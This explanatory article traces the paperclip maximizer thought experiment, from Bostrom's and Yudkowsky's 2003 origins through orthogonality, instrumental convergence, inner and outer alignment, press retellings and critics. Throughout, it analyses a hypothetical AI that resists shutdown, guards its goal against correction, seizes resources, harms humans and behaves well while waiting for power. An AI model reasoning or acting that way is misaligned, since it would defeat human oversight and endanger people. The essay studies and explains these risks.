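# How the paperclip maximizer and other cartoonish examples shaped perceptions of AI risk

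## What was the paperclip maximizer meant to show?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In it, an enormously capable machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible uses everything within reach to get them, including the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small American nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea into circulation in 2003. It has since become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone, and has spread widely into journalism, games and jokes.

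Several of the best-known ideas about danger from AI are deliberately silly, like the paperclip maximizer. Roko's basilisk, for instance, is an argument from 2010 that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. Many people first learned about the subject through such examples, and some read them literally, as forecasts rather than illustrations of a principle. To judge that reading, one needs to know the principle the paperclips illustrate, which can be stated without mentioning paperclips.

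### The ideas underneath

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to dealing with others and judging wisely. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify because it was clever only at chess. The scientific community achieves things that no single person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single intellect that someone could talk with in real time.

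A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In this literature, an agent "wants" paperclips if it reliably picks whichever action it expects to lead to the most of them, whether or not it feels anything.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published nine years after the paperclip example, gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. He replies to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are pointless and come to want something better by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which can serve any goal. He borrows an example from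 the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit held that such preferences are irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a flawless planner. Similarly, he argues that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

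Bostrom hedged the thesis by noting that a very unintelligent system may have no room for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, and he added in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal would be easy in practice. He thought simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build in than anything like human values.

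The other half of the theory is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around. Another is keeping the goal intact, because an agent that stopped wanting paperclips tomorrow would end up with fewer of them. Bostrom was building on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had called such tendencies "drives" and whose list also included self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word. He observed that most people file a tax return because trouble over taxes would get in the way of almost everything else they want, and nobody would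 say they have a drive to do it. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own final goal to make its promises credible to others.

### The argument and its arithmetic

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence would not necessarily care about people, and its final goal could be as arbitrary as making paperclips. Making more paperclips takes more metal, energy and time. By instrumental convergence, the machine therefore has reason to gather resources, improve itself, stay switched on and stop anyone from changing its goal. People live where the resources are and could switch the machine off, so it has a reason to overpower them if it is powerful enough. It has no reason to hold back, because nothing in its goal concerns them.

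None of these steps involves malice. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered summary of his position, which Econlib (2016) published. In it, he described the drawback of leaving a person alive as "an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the neighbouring claims too full of jargon to judge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has questioned whether it is fair to call such a machine a "psychopath", because the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to it.

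In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defined the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Because utility is linear, the trillionth clip counts for as much as the first if it lasts as long. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each possible number of clips by its probability and takes the action with the largest total. The calculation below counts only clips, not how long they last.

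A factory that makes a billion paperclips a year would make a trillion (10¹²) in 1,000 years. The Earth has a mass of about 6×10²⁴ kilograms, roughly a third of it iron, which would yield about 2×10²⁷ clips at a gram each. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected paperclips can either run the factory undisturbed for those 1,000 years or give it up to try to get all the iron, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and no clips if it fails. The attempt has an expected yield of 10⁻¹² × 2×10²⁷, or 2×10¹⁵ clips, which is two thousand times the factory's output, so the agent makes the attempt. It would prefer the attempt until the chance of success fell below about 5×10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion.

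The same numbers show the scale of Yudkowsky's foregone paperclips. An adult body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four clips. All of humanity would make some 30 billion, which the factory could produce in three decades. On these figures, people matter to the agent because they live on the ore and might interfere, not because of their atoms.

An agent of this kind also has reason to wait, and to behave well for as long as doing so improves its odds of success. If a year of quiet factory work raised its chance from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, that year would add 2×10¹⁵ expected clips, on top of those the factory made in the meantime.

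This reasoning doesn't depend on paperclips. If the factory used the same steel to make staples weighing a thirtieth of a gram each, both sides of the comparison would grow thirtyfold, to 3×10¹³ staples from the factory and an expected 6×10¹⁶ from the attempt, and the ratio would still be two thousand. An agent that wants digits of pi needs computers instead of wire, but computers also take matter and energy.

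The shape of the goal, however, matters a great deal. The table compares the linear agent with one that places no value on clips beyond the first trillion and one that values clips by their logarithm, so that each tenfold increase adds the same value. Failure counts as zero for all three.

| How the agent values clips | Value of the factory | Value of a one-in-a-trillion attempt | Chance of success above which it prefers the attempt |
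|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, without limit | 10¹² | 2×10¹⁵ | 5×10⁻¹⁶ |
| Linearly up to 10¹², nothing beyond | 10¹² | 1 | None: it always prefers the factory |
| By the logarithm (base 10) | 12 | 3×10⁻¹¹ | 44% |

A cap removes the motive for taking the planet but only weakens the other motives. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that someone closes the factory on its first day. That risk lowers the capped agent's expected output by a billion clips, a full year's production, so the agent still gains by disabling the switch. Because its goal counts only clips, it has no reason to hold back. The logarithmic agent refuses gambles it will probably lose but accepts ones it will probably win, so it would be restrained only while it was weak. The full version of the example, in which the agent consumes the planet, therefore requires an open-ended goal and a great deal of power, and critics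 have attacked both assumptions.

### Two passages in a six-page paper

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains none of this arithmetic. It is a six-page conference paper, and he warned in the introduction that space allowed only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". He was describing the whole paper, but the description also fits the paperclip example, which takes up very little of it.

Paperclips first come up in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies, where Bostrom argues against anthropomorphism, the habit of picturing machines with human psychology. He notes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could quite well have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no wish to rebel. It could equally have a sole goal that is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt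 to change it. Bostrom uses both examples to show that human motives are a poor guide to artificial ones. He describes no deaths in this passage and makes no predictions.

The paperclip machine's persistence in its goal has a hopeful counterpart later in the paper. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be expected not to give up its friendliness, for the same reason that a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. An agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard the change nearly always looks bad. He took this as a good reason to build machines with one explicit top goal. Readers who know the later debate may find that surprising, since a single explicit top goal is what makes the paperclip machine so frightening.

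Near the end of the paper, Bostrom discussed how things could go wrong. A "well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It would then start transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom also described two other failures. The builders might make a machine that serves only themselves, or they might create a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to people now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. He called the false utopia the subtler failure. Earlier in the paper, he had suggested a partial remedy. Builders need not spell out every detail of the goal, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant, which would reduce the harm from "infelicitous wording".

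The paper ends by arguing that the way to minimize overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which readers might not expect from its paperclip example. The example showed why care was needed, but Bostrom also saw reasons for speed. He thought that superintelligence, if feasible, would probably come sooner or later, and that it could then help with other dangers, above all the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive that and then superintelligence as well.

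### Who thought of it first

The earliest confirmed public mention is Yudkowsky's. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological progress, that the hostile AIs he feared would have none of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the image. Bostrom's conference ran from 28 July to 2 August in Baden-Baden, and the paper was on his website by 5 August.

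Those dates do not settle the matter, because authors submit conference papers months ahead, and Bostrom may have written his before or after March. Each man knew the other's work. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Bostrom cites, also analyses how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, the point Bostrom used the paperclips to illustrate. Bostrom credited nobody for the example. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 that, as far as he knew, it was his. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message in which, as he recalled, he had described an AI that escapes control and fills space with molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody appears to have found it.

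The lack of an earlier mention is weak evidence. A forum user who searched the archives with an AI assistant found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. The same search dated their first appearance on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) was already discussing a "paperclip optimization process" there with Keith Henson, another member, on 15 February 2004. Since the search missed this exchange, it could have missed others.

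According to its edit history, the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky's followers gathered, first credited the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention paperclips in public and Bostrom was the first to explain the example in print. Either may have had the idea first, or they may have reached it together.

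Neither man was the first to have the underlying idea. In the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported an older suggestion by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Minsky imagined that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. This illustrates instrumental convergence more clearly than the paperclips do, because mathematicians would value the answer and a single proof would complete the task. But Minsky's version lacks the shock of a vast intellect pursuing an arbitrary, worthless goal.

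The lists where Yudkowsky used the image also help explain its tone. Their members argued about the end of the world in technical language and also joked about it. In October 2003 he posted *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, a humorous piece in the format of a role-playing game, in which players who fail badly at building a safe AI roll dice to learn the consequences. He did not need to tell these readers that the paperclips were a figure of speech.

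### One object, two lessons

Bostrom's paperclip machine perfectly pursues the wrong goal because its programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system. Researchers now call this an outer alignment failure, in which people give an AI a goal that doesn't match their own. In an inner alignment failure, people specify one goal, but training produces an AI that pursues another. Yudkowsky has said he meant the inner kind. In December 2018 he described the original idea as a superintelligence whose utility function looks "randomly-rolled" from a human point of view, and which happens to get the most utility per gram from tiny molecular structures that resemble a paperclip.

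In Bostrom's version, the builders make a mistake in the specification, while in Yudkowsky's the specification might be excellent and the system still ends up with the wrong aim. For example, a system trained to be helpful might do well in training but acquire some other aim that went along with helpfulness under those conditions. Once able to rearrange matter, it would look for whatever satisfies that aim with the fewest resources, which turns out to be a molecule of a certain shape that nobody asked for. Better wording might prevent the failure Bostrom describes, and so might his proposal to let the machine work out what its programmers meant. Neither would help in Yudkowsky's version, because the wording never determined the machine's goals.

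Yudkowsky's messages from the period are less clear-cut than his later account. On 10 May 2003, two months after the first paperclips, Yudkowsky (2003) told Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, that the "scary part" was somebody getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI was "not doing what they thought it would". That sounds like an outer failure. He also wrote that the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said", which could describe either an outer or an inner failure. In the exchange of February 2004 he remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course", as though people would build one on purpose. The terms inner and outer alignment came into use only around 2019, so it would be unreasonable to expect Yudkowsky to draw the distinction in 2003, and these remarks cannot show what he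 had in mind in March of that year. They do suggest that readers who understood the example as Bostrom did were not being careless.

Another image from the same weeks came from an exchange with Hibbard, who had proposed that AIs should learn to value human happiness, and that experts in human behaviour should train them to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky answered on 29 May 2003, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted the next day. A drug that produced euphoria would satisfy such a goal, he wrote, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the scheme would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it could not win the fight. The AI in the factory example waits in the same way, which is a serious problem for anybody who hopes to test an AI's goals by watching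 how it behaves. Hibbard replied that intelligence is essentially a simulation model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky changed the example from mannequins to smiling faces, describing an AI "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces" because its makers had used smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Hibbard had already objected when a draft circulated two years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general to supervised learning and reinforcement, in which a system learns from labelled examples or rewards, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard (2006) denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem. They disagreed about whether the method itself produces the absurd outcome or only a weak version of it does. A system that recognises smiles and knows nothing else will accept a mannequin,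 but it is much less obvious that one with a rich model of human beings would. Yudkowsky still has an answer, since an AI may know that a mannequin is not a happy person and yet have acquired a goal that mannequins satisfy.

The smiling faces example is hard to classify as an outer or an inner failure. If the builders specified smiles as the goal, they chose badly and got what they asked for, which is an outer failure. If they meant happiness but the system learned to pursue smiles from the examples they showed it, training went wrong, which is an inner failure. The example fits both explanations, whereas with paperclips one has to choose between them. Someone had also actually proposed a goal close to smiles.

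Yudkowsky's account of his intentions eventually led to a new name for the thought experiment. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, shared with LessWrong and last revised in April 2023, describes an AI that maximizes "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". In a historical note, the editors explain that many people thought the original was about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and so drew the outer lesson. One version of the note stated as fact that the inner lesson was the intended one. An editor later changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, which is as much as the record supports.

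The word "squiggle" is useful because no one could mistake making squiggles for an instruction that a factory owner might give. But it hides the failure Bostrom described in print, in which the machine is given such an instruction, and which is just as real a possibility. The argument that the machine would seek resources and resist being switched off applies under either name, since it begins only once the machine has its goal, however it got it. The editors did not apply the change consistently, and a few lines below the new definition the machine is still improving its own intelligence in order to accumulate paperclips.

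## How did the paperclip maximizer become a joke and a standard reference?

For about ten years after 2003, the paperclip maximizer circulated mainly among people who already knew the theory behind it. On LessWrong it became a stock character. In September 2008 Yudkowsky used it in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, his version of a puzzle in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He thought the usual story about two arrested criminals misled readers because they feel some sympathy for the partner. He replaced the partner with a paperclip maximizer and set human lives against paperclips so that readers would feel the full temptation to betray.

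Posts listed on the Alignment Forum wiki show how much members elaborated on the character. They wrote about extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers in 2010 and their ethical dilemmas in 2011. The question of whether a "paperclipper" would be better than nothing drew 116 comments in 2013, and in October 2017 somebody posted a Halloween costume. Mentions elsewhere were unusual enough for members to report them. In July 2011, Carl Shulman noted that Daniel H. Wilson, who wrote the robot-uprising novel *Robopocalypse*, had cited the scenario.

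According to LessWrong's wiki, one member used the account "Clippy" to comment as a paperclip maximizer that had not yet made itself vastly more intelligent and was trying to talk to humans. The name recalls the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help to users of Microsoft Office in the late 1990s. A Facebook page, Clippius Maximus, commented on current events from Clippy's point of view.

According to the wiki's editors, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because they carry little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The same blandness makes the example funny. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, compared it to a koan, a Zen riddle, because it sounds "totally insane" until the reader grasps orthogonality, and then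 everything fits. The commenter was replying to *Creative Writing Contest Metric Chasing*, a story whose author hoped to "dethrone" the paperclips with a more credible threat. The commenter doubted that anyone could. Most people on LessWrong understood orthogonality before they heard the joke, while newspaper readers came across the example first.

### Bostrom takes it to the press

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. On 3 August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which The Register (2015) was still quoting the following spring. Bostrom told Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that "maybe six people" were working full time on how to control a superintelligent machine, and that he hoped the book would bring in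 more.

The paperclip example takes up little of the book, as it did of the 2003 paper. In a chapter on what could go wrong, Bostrom imagined an AI that manages production in a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The example was more prominent in the interviews. Andrew Leonard opened Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) with Bostrom explaining how an AI could destroy humanity by making too many paperclips, then assured readers, "It's not a joke."

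Bostrom told both Leonard and Miles that the machine would have reason to kill people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer clips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could become clips. The remark about atoms echoes Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky didn't specify the use, and naming paperclips makes the line easier to remember but the economic argument weaker, since a human body contains so little iron.

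Miles asked whether one could simply limit the machine to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that it would then maximize the probability of having hit the target exactly, so after finishing it might recount the clips or develop a more accurate counting device as big as a planet. The capped agent in the earlier arithmetic kept to its factory because it would have lost a trillion clips if it had tried to seize the planet and failed. A machine that had already made its thousand clips would not lose them in a failed attempt. If it put the chance of a miscount at one in a million, a giant counter could slightly reduce that doubt, and the machine would have no other use for the planet. An agent that needed only 99 per cent certainty would have no reason to build the counter, so the trouble comes from maximizing and not from the number of clips.

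Leonard also heard about machines that make people smile by paralysing their facial muscles, and about a universe full of vats of brain tissue in permanent pleasure. These examples are more disturbing than paperclips and closer to goals that somebody might really choose, as Hibbard had done, but later journalists rarely mentioned them. Leonard himself thought paperclip doom was "kind of dumb", because a machine that clever ought to understand what people meant.

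### Paperclips against the Terminator

In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Angela Chen (2014) reported that Bostrom used the example to replace two common pictures of AI. He told her that people imagine a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd, and that science fiction leads them to expect a hostile organisation that programs software to conquer the world. He thought the danger could arise without evil motives, from a powerful and wholly nonhuman agent that lacks common sense.

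Bostrom had to displace a picture of AI that came mainly from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which Skynet, a military AI, sends killer robots to hunt down the surviving humans. Even his own publisher, Oxford University Press, opened *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) with a sentence that ran from mechanical Turks to *The Terminator*. Leonard wrote of the leap "from Siri to Skynet", and the magazine Reason called its interview *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse* (2014). The Register noted that references to *The Terminator* and Isaac Asimov "abounded" when Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced their fears about AI. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that articles kept appearing with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face on them. He insisted that the serious argument concerned indifference, not malevolence, and that critics often attacked film plots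 instead.

In the articles themselves, journalists usually did take Bostrom's point. Chen's opening line ruled out "an evil robot overlord". The Economist's *Frankenstein's paperclips* (2016) called the scenario "apparently silly" and explained its serious point, that AIs need not have human-like motives. In September 2026, newspapers were explaining extinction risk again after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted, Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal told readers that people with these fears do not usually expect *The Terminator* to come true. He wrote that a misaligned AI could see killing humans simply as a necessary step toward its goals.

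The same articles still described dangerous AI as evil or malevolent. The Economist described an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI as a request that AIs "do not turn evil". An article in the NZ Herald quoted Bostrom on a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe" and in the next sentence listed "potentially malevolent computers" among his concerns. After dismissing the hostile robots, Schechner described how a "malevolent AI system" might spread a bioweapon. Writers can follow the argument about indifference and still use words that imply malice, perhaps because English has few words for a killer without ill will.

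Bostrom's interviews made the contrast between the paperclip machine and Skynet less sharp than it had been in 2003. In the *Terminator* series, Skynet attacks humanity after its operators try to shut it down. The paperclip machine that Bostrom described to Leonard is indifferent to people's welfare, but it "might get rid of humans right away, because they could pose a threat". Skynet still differs in fighting for its own survival, while the paperclip machine protects itself only to make clips and would melt itself down if that produced more of them. But if a reader hears only that an AI kills everyone before they can switch it off, the story is the same as the film's.

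According to The Economist's article, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, called the paperclip scenario "unrealistic" but thought Bostrom was right to ask about the goals of AI systems. DeepMind was already working on the problem the scenario illustrated, and had just published a paper with Bostrom's institute on adding off switches to AI systems.

### Playing the machine

In October 2017, a free browser game brought the paperclip maximizer to people who had never read about AI risk. Frank Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, had read *Superintelligence* and spent time on LessWrong. He was teaching himself JavaScript and thought it would be funny to make a game about an AI that makes paperclips. He expected *Universal Paperclips* to take him a weekend, but it took nine months. According to Wired, 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most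 of them to the end.

The player begins with a page of plain text and a button that makes one paperclip. Selling clips brings in money for wire, advertising and machines that make more clips. Human supervisors grant the player "trust", which allows more processors and memory, and the player can earn more of it by curing cancer or fixing global warming. Eventually the player has enough computing power to release the HypnoDrones, which bring the world under the AI's control. Customers, prices and money disappear from the screen, and the player harvests the planet, then sends self-copying probes into space. The game ends when the player has used up all the matter in the universe and made about 3×10⁵⁵ clips. "The numbers get really weird once you throw humans under the bus," Lantz said. At one gram per clip, the whole Earth supplies about 6×10²⁷ clips, or one part in 5×10²⁷ of the total.

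Lantz thought that games demonstrate the orthogonality thesis because every player pursues a goal set arbitrarily by the rules. He said that a player of an addictive game learns firsthand "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Adam Rogers, who wrote the Wired article, unintentionally illustrated this. He had used his resources badly and sat for hours without enough memory to release the drones, until Lantz told him how to cheat by typing a command into the browser. Although Rogers already knew how the game ended, he entered the command and destroyed the game's world.

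Yudkowsky spent some hours playing an early version of the game and approved of the AI's strategy. The AI builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready, and no long war follows. The player waits for the same reason as the agent in the factory arithmetic. The player also doesn't have to hate anyone to release the drones, which are just the next upgrade on the list.

Later in the game, some of the probes drift away from the goal of making paperclips, become "Drifters" and fight the player for the remaining matter. This puts the player in the position of the programmers, who built agents for one purpose and got agents with another. It is the closest the game comes to the lesson about inner alignment, which Yudkowsky explained plainly to Rogers more than a year before the December 2018 statement described above. As the AI improves, he said, its makers "lose control of what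 goal it is carrying out". The player's own AI keeps its goal of making paperclips, as in the simpler version of the story.

It is hard to tell how much players learned from the game. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* connected it to Bostrom's argument and described a superintelligence that is "non-malevolent but still extinction-causing". The reviewer in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* came to feel more like an amateur researcher lending computer power to a rehearsal for extinction than like an AI. Another reviewer enjoyed the game but could not work out what Lantz was trying to say. People also play clicker games because they like watching numbers rise, and they can do that without thinking about orthogonality.

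By then the joke was widely known. Bostrom's assistant told Rogers that Bostrom had looked at the game but was not giving quotes because so many people had asked. Know Your Meme, a catalogue of internet jokes, lists a Reddit thread that invites users to play an escaped paperclip maximizer and explain how they would destroy the world. A news story headlined *OpenAI's offices were sent thousands of paper clips in an elaborate prank* reported that an employee of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had sent the clips to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. They were shaped like OpenAI's spiral logo and were meant as a jibe at the company's approach to safety.

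### What the retellings changed

Readers outside the industry did need an explanation, and a comment on the prank story gave one. In this version, an AI that operates a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It strips the planet of metal, then melts down every human for the trace iron in their blood. Hardly any of this comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, where no one runs a factory, gives an order or is killed to keep an AI from being switched off. Bostrom did write that a superintelligence "could kill off all other agents", but in a general passage about its power, not about paperclips.

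Other writers have credited the 2003 text with the later material. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) dates the example to that year, then describes a machine that resists being shut down and converts the atoms of human beings. A 2023 IFLScience article was more careful and gave the source of each quotation, but it promised a "good old-fashioned skull-crushing AI apocalypse" and attributed it to a "much simpler AI", although the argument requires an AI smarter than any human. In The Irish Times in September 2026, Mark O'Connell put the AI "in the service of a stationery company" and described someone giving it instructions.

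Bostrom, not journalists, added most of these details. He put the factory in *Superintelligence* and gave the AI's two reasons for killing people in the 2014 interviews. He also supplied the order to make clips. In Vice's *Simulated Universe Thinker Nick Bostrom Hasn't Stopped Believing*, he imagined that "we ask it to make as many paper clips as possible", perhaps because we built it to run our paperclip factory. The table shows where each detail came from.

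| Detail missing from the 2003 paperclip passages | Bostrom's own later use | Retellings that include it |
|---|---|---|
| A factory or company that uses the AI | *Superintelligence*; Vice | The Irish Times; the comment on the prank story |
| An instruction or request to make clips | Vice | Schechner; The Irish Times; the comment on the prank story |
| Resistance to being switched off | Miles; Salon; Vice | TDWI; IFLScience |
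| Human bodies as raw material | Miles; Salon; Vice | TDWI; IFLScience; Schechner; The Irish Times; NZ Herald |
| Iron from people's blood | None found | The comment on the prank story |

The details these writers invented are minor by comparison. O'Connell turned the factory into a stationery company, and the commenter, after hearing that the machine needs atoms, worked out which atoms a paperclip would need. Vice's writer summarised Bostrom's vision as "vast arrays of human batteries", an image from *The Matrix*. In The Economist's version the AI "decides" to amass paperclips, as if it had chosen the goal itself. Leonard himself wrote that it "doesn't have to be paper clips" and that one should be careful what one wishes for, but later accounts have attributed those lines to Bostrom. This error does little harm, because the 2003 paper contains nearly the same warning about wishes.

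The omissions from retellings matter more than the additions. Most retellings leave out the programmers' mistake. If somebody has told the machine to make paperclips, the fault lies in the command, and readers will suggest a better one. The hopeful half of the 2003 paper also disappeared, along with the example's original purpose as a warning against anthropomorphism. Schechner gave the scenario one sentence, calling it "one common thought experiment", and named no author. A standard reference doesn't need a named author, but his readers got no hint that the paperclips stood for goals in general.

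### The company as paperclip maximizer

Once the story featured a company, critics could make the company the villain. In December 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay in BuzzFeed News that began with Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that such a machine does what every technology start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined a superintelligence in its own image. He thought that both the machine and corporations lack insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

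Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a related argument that month in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He described corporations as old and very slow AIs. He argued that whether a company makes cars, beer or insurance policies, it needs revenue to avoid going bankrupt or being taken over by a bigger company. He called this instrumental convergence, which is Bostrom's term. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, has since applied the image of the paperclip maximizer to the AI industry.

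O'Connell's essay belongs to the same tradition. He spent months among Bostrom's circle for *To Be a Machine* (2017) and did not believe the scenario then or in 2026. He suspects that talk of apocalypse helps AI companies raise money, because a product that could end the world sounds worth owning. But he finds a "poetic truth" in the scenario, and calls present-day techno-capitalism "a paper clip maximiser that treats human lives as little more than raw material". Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors over the use of their books, and he jokes that wiping out life on Earth to avoid the payment would be a classic paperclip scenario.

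This version keeps almost all of the idea of instrumental convergence. O'Connell complains that Silicon Valley lobbies against regulation, which resembles the machine's resistance to any change in its goal. The version also keeps the absence of malice, since a company can harm people without anyone there hating them.

Orthogonality applies less well to companies, because profit is far from an arbitrary goal. People chose it because they benefit from it, and a company that wiped out its customers would have no revenue. A company also works through employees, who can refuse or resign, and governments can fine it or break it up. Bostrom had rejected the comparison in 2003 on other grounds. He did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences, and noted that both perform much worse than individual humans in many fields. Chiang and Stross could answer that their comparison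 does not require superintelligence, and that companies do serious damage without it.

Chiang and O'Connell largely replace the fear of a runaway machine with the corporate reading, but the two are compatible. If a company is under pressure not to slow down, its programmers are more likely to make the sort of mistake in a goal system that Bostrom described, and less likely to find it in time.

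## Does the example fail when it is read as a prediction?

Bostrom does not predict in his 2003 paper that anyone will build a paperclip machine. Paperclips stand for any arbitrary goal a machine might end up with, and LessWrong's wiki editors liked them partly because nobody is likely to build such a machine. The example's defenders therefore accept the objection that no one ever will, though headlines such as IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (2026) give readers some reason to expect a forecast.

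Paperclips are one of many goals a machine might end up with, so that particular outcome can be very unlikely even if the broader danger is real. In the same way, any given ticket in a lottery of ten thousand will almost certainly lose, but some ticket will win if the organisers hold the draw. To show that the danger is unreal, a critic has to show that one of the argument's premises is unlikely to hold: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, an open-ended goal that leaves people out, or the power to act on that goal.

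The comparison also shows a limit of the example, which doesn't give the odds that a draw will take place. Yudkowsky does make a grim forecast, but he needs other grounds for it. Someone can accept every step of the paperclip argument as a possibility and still think his forecast is wrong.

Some critics have objected to assumptions that are not part of the example. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued in Scientific American that a computer which "wants" to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who said that an AI that wants anything will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. But the agent's "wanting" is only a reliable pattern of choice and requires no feelings. A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also identified his assumption that a superintelligence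 would need consciousness or emotions to threaten anyone. Chorost's remark is more reasonable than Shermer's use of it, because an agent with a goal does have something to lose, and people could deter it by threatening its output for as long as they remained stronger.

In Bostrom's interviews, the machine has a reason to get rid of people because they can switch it off. *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat* gets this backwards when it describes a machine that "apparently doesn't have an off switch". A reader who thinks the builders forgot the switch will conclude that adding one would solve the problem.

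### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, discussed the paperclip machine, the smiling faces and an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He called all such scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require humans clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He wrote that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maître d' over its head only in a television comedy. In his view, weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself.

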